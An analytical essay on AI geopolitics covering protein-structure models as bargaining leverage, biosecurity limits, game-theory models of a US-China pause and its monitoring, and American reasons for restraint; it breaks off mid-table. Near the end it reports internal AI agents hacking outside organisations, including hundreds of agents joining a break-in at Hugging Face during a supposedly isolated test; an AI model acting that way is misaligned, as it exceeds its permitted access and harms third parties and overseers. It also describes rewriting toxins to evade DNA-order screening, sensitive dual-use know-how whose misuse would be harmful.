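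ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, seems to have closed the gap. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) dates the company's first Protenix model to January 2025. ByteDance claims that Protenix-v1, released in February 2026, outperforms AlphaFold 3 with the same model size, computing budget and training-data cut-off date. Ramon and colleagues at Imperial College London and Cambridge independently tested Protenix-v2, released in April. It led AlphaFold 3 by 14 complexes out of 200, a difference that only just reaches statistical significance. They tested only antibodies, so the result does not establish that Protenix-v2 is better in general.

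ByteDance lets anyone use Protenix commercially, so a British start-up that is not allowed to use AlphaFold 3 can use the Chinese model instead. Protenix is not entirely a Chinese achievement, since ByteDance's project page on PyPI, *Protenix*, advertises jobs on the team in both Beijing and Seattle.

AlphaFold 3's advantage over AlphaFold 2 was also smaller than the restrictions might suggest. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found the newer system slightly better at predicting protein complexes, but the difference disappeared when researchers had AlphaFold 2 generate a very large number of candidate structures. Anyone with enough computing power could therefore make up for much of what DeepMind was withholding by running AlphaFold 2, which was already publicly available.

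Chinese groups now do very well at CASP. The top three entries for single proteins in 2024 all came from Jianyi Yang's laboratory at Shandong University, and *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* attributes their success partly to good use of AlphaFold 3. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places at the 2026 contest in Rome. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best result.

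By 2024 the CASP assessors considered the folding of single protein domains nearly solved. Protein complexes are harder to predict, and researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work. DeepMind has largely moved on from structure prediction and has dissolved the AlphaFold team. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold 2, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that scientists were not alarmed, because outsiders had already reproduced and extended much of the work.

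### Four ways to turn a capability into leverage

A government might present a capability like AlphaFold as a sign of what its researchers can do, withhold access to it, offer to share its benefits, or seek to exempt such work from any limits.

AlphaFold was a credible signal of British capability because CASP is a blind test with outside assessors, so no foreign government had to take DeepMind's word for the result. Other states would want an agreement to include a country whose researchers can suddenly pull that far ahead, because a breakout might start there. But the signal reflects the abilities of particular people, who can leave. Jumper's new employer is based in San Francisco, and some of his former colleagues have also left DeepMind. A result from 2020 is weak evidence of what researchers in London could do in 2027, and China can now point to more recent wins.

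Britain would gain almost no leverage over China by withholding access to AlphaFold. To cut China off during a dispute, ministers would have to ask Google to block Chinese users from the AlphaFold 3 server, and Google could refuse. Even if Google agreed, Chinese researchers would still have AlphaFold 2's code, their downloaded copies of the database, and Protenix.

Publication is the main reason for this, and foreign ownership makes it worse. Even if DeepMind had published nothing, a rival could have started from the same training data, because the Protein Data Bank is open to everyone and partners in several countries maintain it. Secrecy about the method might have delayed rivals by a few more years. Isomorphic has kept IsoDDE proprietary, so it may show how long such a delay lasts, but any advantage from that secrecy belongs to Alphabet and the other shareholders.

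Offering to share the benefits, a common proposal for international AI agreements, would not give Britain much more leverage. Governments can already download 260 million protein structures for free, so none will make concessions to get them. Medicines from Isomorphic would be worth offering if they work, though the company would decide who gets them and at what price.

A government has more to trade when it pays for a scarce input to AI, such as training data. In 2025 Britain committed up to £8 million to OpenBind, a consortium at the Diamond Light Source in Oxfordshire that is measuring how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. These data are expensive to produce and useful for training the next generation of models. Britain could in principle have kept them for partners who gave something in return, but the consortium plans to publish them, which is probably better for medicine.

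Unlike the other three, an exemption is a favour that a state has to ask of its rivals, and they can demand something in return. It becomes leverage only when they need the state's signature badly enough to concede.

A limit on the largest training runs would not affect protein-structure prediction, so no country would need to ask for an exemption. In 2024 Nvidia engineers reported completing AlphaFold's initial training in ten hours on 2,080 H100 chips. Even if the chips had run at peak speed throughout, that would be under 10²³ operations, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold for frontier models. The protein models are also much smaller. Protenix-v1 has 368 million parameters, while Meituan claims a trillion for its model.

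General-purpose models complicate an exemption for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins designed by GPT-6 models showed evidence of binding to five targets in the laboratory. If the best model for biology is also the best at hacking and programming, a lab could use the exemption for almost any large training run by describing it as medical research.

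But specialised tools are still much better than general models at predicting structures. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) tested 12 general coding agents on proteins from the 2024 CASP contest. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without it. On proteins with no similar known structure, even agents with the databases averaged less than half of AlphaFold 3's score. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that general models rely on what they remember from training. An exemption for small, specialised models would therefore protect most of this research for now. Inspectors could also check the size of a training run more easily than its purpose.

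### Why hacking skill bargains differently

A protein structure that DeepMind predicts is just as useful to a British scientist when a Chinese scientist has it too. The value of advanced hacking skill, by contrast, depends on who else has it. If one country's model can find flaws in another country's power grid, the second country wants either the same model, so that it can find and fix the flaws first, or a promise that the first country will not attack. AlphaFold gives Britain nothing comparable to promise, because no government would pay Britain to stop predicting protein structures.

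Access is also much easier to withhold while a lab keeps the weights to itself, as the US government showed when it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. A few weeks' early access to such a model lets defenders repair their systems before attackers get something similar. Britain lost that kind of access when Anthropic refused to submit its next Mythos model to AISI before release.

Signalling a capability is harder with a hacking model than with AlphaFold. A government that demonstrates an unknown flaw in a rival's software gives the rival a chance to fix it, and may seem to be making a threat. Private testing by a body that both sides trust would partly solve these problems, and AISI has relevant experience from testing Claude Mythos.

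The advantage is temporary in both cases. Software companies fix flaws, rival labs catch up, and the host state would lose control at once if the weights were published or stolen. AlphaFold 3's rivals took about two years to match it on at least one demanding task, working from a detailed paper. Hacking models could spread faster or slower. A host state should expect its best terms early, while no other state can offer the same capability.

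Whoever can control the model has this kind of leverage. For a dangerous system built at DeepMind, that would mainly be Google and the American government.

### Should governments limit biological models?

Some biosecurity researchers think certain biological models belong in the same category as hacking models. They worry more about models that design new proteins or whole genomes than about structure prediction, since knowing a toxin's shape is a long way from making a weapon. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Some of those viruses worked in the laboratory. A similar method applied to human viruses could do enormous harm, and vaccines take much longer to produce than software patches.

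The following month a team led by Microsoft scientists described a more immediate weakness. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. The team used openly available design tools to rewrite toxins and other dangerous proteins, and the screening software missed many of the new versions. After updates, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The team ran the tests on computers and did not make the toxins.

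Proposals for limits include safety tests before release, restricted access to weights, and leaving dangerous data out of training. The Arc Institute left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants out of the training data for its genome model Evo 2. President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. AlphaFold's initial training would have fallen below both thresholds.

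Researchers who favour openness reply that the same tools are needed for defence. The AlphaFold database has an open collection of proteins from viruses with pandemic potential, meant to help people develop vaccines and antiviral drugs. The Tianjin team says its models are already contributing to research on viral diseases and to screening antibody drugs. Restrictions would probably hurt small laboratories and start-ups most, because they cannot easily train their own models.

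Many protein designers would rather control the step where a digital design becomes a physical substance. In 2024 a group that included Baker published a statement, since signed by more than 170 scientists, arguing that the benefits of AI protein design far outweigh its current risks. The signatories promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The Microsoft study supports placing controls at this step, but it also gives a reason not to rely on them alone, since the screening failed until someone thought to test it.

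The case for openness in structure prediction is much stronger than the case for restriction, because the tools are already public, their medical value is large, and a ban would mostly inconvenience people who obey it. The case for openness is weaker for a future model that could design a working human virus, because nobody could take back the weights once a developer published them, and screening of DNA orders would have to catch every dangerous one.

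A limit on models of that kind would have to include China. ByteDance already offers a free protein-design system, PXDesign, and claims it succeeds in laboratory tests two to six times as often as earlier methods, including DeepMind's AlphaProteo. If the United States and Britain kept their most dangerous biological models closed while a Chinese company published an equivalent, their restraint would achieve very little. Beijing could therefore offer them a commitment they want, that Chinese developers would also keep such models closed, and it has the domestic authority to enforce it.

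## How a lead or a lag changes the willingness to stop

Beijing could probably make Chinese developers keep their most dangerous models closed. Its willingness to do so depends largely on what it expects Washington to do, and Washington is just as unsure what Beijing would do.

Game theorists set out this kind of choice as a table of payoffs. The numbers below come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause agreement between a leader and a follower. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's, in arbitrary units.

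| | Follower stops | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader stops** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In Gan's model, each state values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and a catastrophe destroys both. A state that races alone gets full control; otherwise the two share it equally. Gan assumes a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both stop, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and stopping subtracts 0.2. If both stop, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, which is 2.5. A state that races while the other stops gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, which is 3.2.

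In this prisoner's dilemma, the leader does better by racing whether the follower stops (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). The follower has the same incentive, so both race and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had stopped.

Other preference orderings give other results. An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice, so stability depends only on whether each state prefers to stop or race when the other stops, and which it prefers when the other races.

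| If the other stops, a state prefers to | If the other races, it prefers to | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Race | Both race |
| Stop | Race | Both stop, or both race |
| Race | Stop | One races and the other stops |
| Stop | Stop | Both stop |

Game theorists call the second row a stag hunt. Gan does not analyse it, but his formula produces it if a lone racer is more dangerous than he assumes. If the chance of catastrophe with one racer rises from 20 to 36 per cent, racing alone yields 2.4, slightly less than the 2.5 from stopping together. Mutual restraint can then hold without inspectors. It is still fragile, because a state that stops alone now gets only 0.44. With these numbers, a government should stop only if it is at least 85 per cent sure that the other will.

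The third row, the game of chicken, applies when a two-way race is so dangerous that a state would rather lose than join in. In Gan's formula, this happens once the risk passes about 53 per cent.

A government's beliefs about danger matter as much as its place in the race. It will be tempted to race alone if it expects the winner to control a powerful tool, but it has much less reason to cheat if it expects the winner to lose control of the AI.

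Monitoring can also turn the first row into the second. If a state that races in secret is likely enough to be caught, it no longer gains on average from cheating, and both states can stop. How much monitoring this takes depends on how quickly a cheater could gain an advantage, which depends on how far ahead one state is.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones, though the methods differ a good deal.

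Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, runs its own tests and then uses a technique from educational testing to estimate the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counts back from the day an open model's weights came out to the first day a public proprietary model had scored at least as well.

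CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) names the American models that match Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and their release dates give the lag. There are two estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3, one from Raschka and one from the analyst Chris McGuire. In a discussion at the American think tank CFR, McGuire used the results of a joint British and American test of hacking ability to estimate a lag of about six months.

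| Chinese models | Lag behind American models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All leading models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, released July 2026 | 95 days overall | Raschka |
| Kimi K3, released July 2026 | About 6 months in hacking | CFR |
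| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights released November 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December | Raschka |

The last row shows one reason the estimates vary. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not get worse in November, but a lag grows every day until the follower releases a better model. An estimate made just after a Chinese release therefore looks much better for China than one made just before.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Zhipu claims that GLM-5.2 is about as good at coding as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, but on an unpublished CAISI software test it scored 41.7 per cent, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 78.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On one set of school mathematics competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. An index that relies on easy or familiar tests will make the two countries look closer than they are. Hacking tests do not always show a wider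 gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the frontier, but GLM-5.2 did relatively better at hacking than overall.

Some estimates give the gap as a percentage, which can make a lag of several months look small. Stanford HAI describes the gap between the top models as almost completely closed, and Business Today (2026) cites the same report as putting the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models, whatever their country, were 8 index points behind the best closed ones. That is about 5 per cent of GPT-5's score, but it corresponded to a lag of four months.

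A lag measured in months can mislead in the other direction, because when the frontier speeds up, a follower can shorten its lag and still be as far behind in ability. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points would equal a lag of seven months, so a four-month lag suggests that the frontier has lately been rising faster.

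It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The Decoder reports that British testers at AISI put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests the lag could be as long as nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. All these figures compare released models. American labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Chinese labs may also have better models than they have shown.

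Six months is a fair working figure for the lag. It was measured, though, while American labs were running at full speed.

### Why a six-month lag might take a year to close

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters for slowing down is how the gap would change if the United States slowed. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from America. Gan builds a similar division into an equation for the follower's rate of progress:

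$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a_B\,e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,\max(F - F_B,\,0)$$

Here $F$ is the leader's capability and $F_B$ is the follower's, both on a scale from 0, for an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for an AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The left-hand side is the follower's speed.

The first term on the right is the follower's own research, which starts from a basic speed, $a_B$. The factor $e^{\gamma t}$ makes research faster as the follower gets more compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so this factor doubles every year. The fraction with $\phi$ represents AI's help with AI research, which in his model makes research ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

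The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Each month it closes a fixed share, $\delta$, of the remaining gap. Gan sets $\delta$ at 10.6 per cent. The term is zero once the follower catches up, because there is nothing left to copy.

Distillation fits this term well because it needs a better model to copy from. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Other help from America would outlast a halt. tilmanr and Schaeffer include smuggled chips in their American part, but those chips would keep working after American labs stopped, so in Gan's equation they belong with the follower's own research.

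Now suppose the leader halts. At first the follower closes the gap quickly, because there is plenty to learn from the leader. As the gap narrows, diffusion fades and the follower has to rely on its own research, which is slow. If $u$ is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, and both research speed and $\delta$ stay constant, then

$$\frac{\text{time to catch up}}{\text{lag}} = \frac{(1+u)\,\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

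When diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, $u$ is 4 and the ratio is almost exactly 2, so a six-month lag takes about a year to close. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would have a $u$ of zero and close the same lag in six months.

In the full model, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. Gan calculates it as the share needed for a six-month lag to take twelve months to close, taking both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model therefore shows how a six-month lag could take a year to close, but it is not evidence that China's would.

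A leader that slowed down without halting could stay ahead for longer, provided it moved at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, that pace takes only 0.86 per cent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. But its lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving it no time to react to a surprise.

The leader gains little from an agreement if the pause lasts only one year. In the simulations, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both states race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for a year and does safety research, and 27 per cent if both pause. A joint pause is valuable because it can last longer, and the risk falls to 7 per cent after two years and 2.3 per cent after three. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first state reaches the top of the scale. If the other state also goes on to reach the top, the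 risk is 79 per cent even with a two-year joint pause.

### How the response window shrinks

During a joint pause, both states stop improving their models but keep adding compute. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74.

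The leader's response window is the time a follower would need to overtake it, less any delay in restarting the leader's own work. An inspection system that usually finds a secret programme within ten months would be good enough at the start of a pause. A year later, the follower would overtake the leader before the inspectors found anything.

The two states can make up for a shorter window by monitoring more closely, up to the point where the monitoring costs more than they are willing to pay. Gan calculates that point from the payoffs in the table above.

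A follower that cheats undetected gains 2.2 over a race (3.2 against 1.0). A follower that complies gains 1.5 (2.5 against 1.0). If inspectors make an average of $m$ findings a month and the window is $w$ months, a cheat escapes detection with probability $e^{-mw}$. Cheating does not pay as long as that probability times 2.2 is at most 1.5, which requires

$$m \times w \geq \ln\left(\frac{2.2}{1.5}\right) \approx 0.383$$

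Each unit of $m$ lowers each state's payoff by 27, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. So $m$ can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by that limit gives the critical window, 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each state's payoff by more than the agreement raises it. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the agreement can no longer hold. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as his test case, the pause lasts five years.

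"Hold" here means only that cheating is a bad bet on average. The minimum level of monitoring needed for that gives inspectors a 32 per cent chance of discovering a cheat in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take roughly three and a half times as much monitoring as either state would pay for. Real governments would probably want that much protection against a decisive defeat, and would sign only if monitoring were much cheaper.

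### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both states verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60 per cent of control in a race | 2.9 |
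| The follower has the leader's compute and is still six months behind | Cannot start |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. In the simulations, it cuts the risk left after a three-year pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the assumed 10 per cent risk of cooperation raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the window to 3.45 months. The agreement then holds until month 31.8, when so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up.

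The equation implies that a freeze on compute would help more than either, because the follower's catch-up time would not fall if its research capacity did not grow. Under a freeze, inspectors would have to count new chips as well as watch training runs, and both states would have to give up the commercial uses of those chips.

The worrying case for Washington is a follower that has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need diffusion. Such a follower closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either state will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin. For the agreement to start at the original cost without diffusion, the leader would need a lead of 11.6 months over a rival with equal compute, 7.3 months over one with half the leader's compute, and 4.9 months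 over one with a quarter.

Gan's follower is much weaker than China appears to be. It can do only as much research on its own as the leader could with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. China has 10 per cent of the world's AI compute and America has 72 per cent. Under Gan's rule for converting compute into research capacity, that would give China about 37 per cent of American capacity, nearly three times what he gives the follower. A follower that strong, still six months behind, falls between two of Gan's cases, one in which the agreement holds until month 8.0 and one in which it holds until month 2.5. Using China's figures in this way is rough, because national totals include chips that serve customers and Chinese researchers may get more or less out of each chip. But the comparison suggests that 18.9 months is optimistic for the two countries today.

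A long lead gives the leader time to respond, but it also gives the follower less reason to sign, because a pause would keep the follower in second place. In Gan's model, if the leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race and keeps the same share in the pause, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. If the follower would win 55 per cent, it lasts until month 25.7. The model treats the length of the lead and the division of control separately, so it does not show which effect is stronger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects the lead to affect the terms as well. A leader with time to spare could tie the end of the limits to a careful judgement of safety, even if that were harder to verify.

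The values behind the payoffs are the weakest inputs. Gan says that no evidence guides the figures for survival and control, and he also chose the game's probabilities of catastrophe. When he replaces those probabilities with the much higher racing risk from his own simulations, the leader would at first rather let a cheating rival win than restart a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible at first, so the agreement can hold only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race more survivable, to month 10.4. If he lowers the risk from full-speed development from 75 to 25 per cent, the agreement fails almost immediately because the danger is too small to justify it.

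Gan also assumes that passing the frozen frontier is a decisive victory. But in his example, even if the follower cheats for the full three years while the leader waits, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, because it has much more compute. A breakout there matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. It could be useful for hacking, since a few months with the best model might be enough to get into a rival's networks.

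### Paying a laggard in discoveries

In Gan's model, knowledge that leaks to the follower endangers the agreement. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), the leader can instead use knowledge to secure an agreement, by offering to share some of its discoveries if the laggard stays out of the race. The two states in this model do research over many rounds. Each discovery brings some benefit, some discoveries harm both states, and the first state to reach transformative AI wins a large prize.

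The leader can more reliably persuade the laggard not to race by sharing discoveries than by paying it, though paying seems simpler. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. If the leader pays every year instead, its lead will eventually grow so long that the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and the leader will stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

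When the prize is large and the smaller discoveries are valuable too, the bargain works only if the gap is moderate. A laggard close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and the leader has no reason to share with one so far behind that it poses no threat. If the smaller discoveries are worth little, the leader can persuade a distant laggard to drop out.

Stafford and Trager model their sharing bargain on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. By their account, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have, though alliances with nuclear powers also helped limit the number. They show that a sharing bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. A leader that hid its best results would usually have to forgo the profits from them.

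A gap of about six months might fall in the workable middle range, but the American offer would be weak because a follower that already gets most of its progress from the leader through distillation and published research has little reason to make concessions for more. The United States would first have to stop these leaks, which would also lengthen the response window (in Gan's model, halving diffusion adds about three months). Chip controls also add time by slowing the follower's own research.

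Safety research is attractive to share because, in Gan's model, it makes the pause safer without helping a cheat catch up. For the same reason, it would not preserve the laggard's ability to race, which gives the leader a reason to comply in Stafford and Trager's model. An agreement might need to provide for sharing both safety research and some knowledge that keeps the laggard able to race.

### What each side learns about the other

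Under Gan's numbers, the leader has a strong reason to find out how much a follower relies on copying. Suppose two followers are both six months behind. The one that mostly copies takes 12 months to catch a halted leader, while the one that does all its own research takes six. At the original monitoring cost, the leader could sign with the copier but not with the other. If it cannot tell them apart, it may refuse both.

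Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) compare how much care states take in a race depending on what they know about each other's capabilities. Gan describes the paper's central concern as how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk. These factors interact because news that a rival is just behind gives a state more reason to cut corners when a small lead decides everything than when second place is still worth having.

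Coe and Vaynman (2020), cited by Gan, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre also learns where the building is, how it gets its power and perhaps how to break into it. One who reads training logs may learn how to build the model. The leader would mainly give away methods, while the follower might reveal that it is weaker than it looks and lose bargaining power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, accepts leaks of sensitive information as a drawback of the treaty.

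Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but leaves out this loss of security. If openness reduced each state's gain from the agreement by a fifth, or 0.3, whether or not anyone cheated, each would give up at most 1.2 for monitoring. The critical window would then rise to about 8.6 months, and the agreement would last about 12 months instead of 18.9. These figures still leave out the help that leaked methods would give a follower planning to cheat.

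States would therefore gain a lot from inspection methods that reveal very little, such as a device that confirms a chip is not training a large model but does not reveal what the chip is doing instead.

### A third state with researchers but little compute

None of these models includes a third state with skilled researchers and few chips. What follows is inference from them.

Such a state would do little research in Gan's sense but could absorb other people's very well. Zhipu is a partial example, though it is a company with a larger country behind it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came out about six months behind. Skilled people can keep a poorly equipped lab fairly close to a moving frontier. If the frontier stopped, they would have less to absorb,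 and their shortage of chips would hold them back.

Gan's formula for a follower without diffusion gives a rough estimate of how long a state would take to catch up with a leader that had paused. A state that was a year behind with 4 per cent of the leader's compute, which is about Britain's ratio to the United States on the available estimates, would need about 22 months to reach the leader's level if it ignored the pause from the first day. That is close to the guess by Scher and colleagues that the next closest actor would undermine an agreement between only the United States and China in a couple of years. If the state waited two years before starting, and its compute grew as fast as everyone else's, it would need only about eight months.

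The third state's signature would matter little when the pause began and much more later. It could also come to matter quickly if the state acquired chips. Finke gives a representative case in which a party might withdraw when a non-signatory has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. He notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build. The United States and China would have good reason to bring such a state in early, while it would still accept modest terms.

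The United Kingdom would probably be willing to stop. Racing alone would give it little chance of strategic control, so it would have little reason to cheat, and it would share in any catastrophe that the larger states caused. But its weak position also limits what it can ask for. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader shares discoveries only with a laggard that could otherwise race, and a state that is a year behind and has few chips poses little threat.

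British experts might be more useful as inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's problem, that inspections can expose information beyond what is needed to check compliance, is most severe when the inspector works for a rival that can use what it learns. A state that has the skill to understand a training log but lacks the compute to exploit it poses less of a risk. The United States and China would each have to believe that this state would not pass the information to the other, and a close ally of either would find it hard to convince them both.

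## What the United States gains and loses from restraint

Researchers have to infer the American government's preferences from what officials say and do, and officials have given different reasons for not pausing AI development. An economist modelling a pause can instead assume what each government prefers.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with Beijing, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) suggests this could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change the American position or that nothing would. Later that month, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an alert system for AI incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according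 to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

If Bessent gave the real reason, proof that China had stopped would remove it. Trump's reason would still apply, because a joint halt would also stop the United States from extending its lead.

### Why Washington wants to stay ahead

In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) made one of the fullest recent cases for keeping the American lead. It describes a future in which the United States tightens its chip controls, stops Chinese labs from distilling American models, and is 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. In the other future it describes, the United States does neither and the two countries are about even. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument because it competes with the Chinese labs it wants to hold back, but many people in Washington share its view.

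The security part of the case is the most convincing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws by itself. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and expects that a government could deploy a new ability of this kind within weeks.

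This is a good argument against stopping alone but a weaker one against stopping together, since neither country would then have a new model with which to surprise the other. The argument then depends on whether each side could detect a secret training run.

The claim that the leader writes the rules has less support. Anthropic argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape how everyone uses it. But the European Union passed the first broad AI law in 2024 while hosting none of the leading labs, and companies follow it because they want European customers. The Trump administration also seems to care a good deal about customers. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who defined the goal as getting as much of the world's AI use as possible onto American models and hardware. If a training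 limit also bound Chinese labs, American companies would not obviously lose customers.

Restraint could cost investors in American AI companies money. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effects of the accompanying stock-market boom. That is modest for the whole economy, but the gains are concentrated. Nvidia alone reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter. Limits on training would make some planned data centres less valuable, though companies would still need chips to run the models they already have.

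Anthropic also argues that a lead helps safety, because in a close race labs feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments hesitate to regulate them. That seems right, but a lead provides this safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it by slowing down. In November, however, Bessent said American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a government always needs the lead for defence, it will never have a good time to slow down.

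### What restraint would protect

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a supposedly isolated security test. Both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have since signed a letter urging Washington to support international efforts to control the pace of automated AI development.

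The Center for American Progress argues that researchers trying to keep control of AI lack time more than money, chips or energy. An agreement between governments could give every lab more time at once.

Restraint by the United States alone would do little to prevent attacks that use Chinese models. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so users can remove any safeguards. Yet the administration's unpublished testing framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, according to the Center for American Progress. American labs may therefore have to delay releases when Chinese labs do not, which gives Washington a reason to want shared testing.

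The American proposal before the September talks was milder. Reuters reported that Washington had suggested asking labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked attacks.

American voters are more cautious than their government. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC reported that most adults think AI is developing too fast. Three polls from 2025 included more specific questions.

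| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
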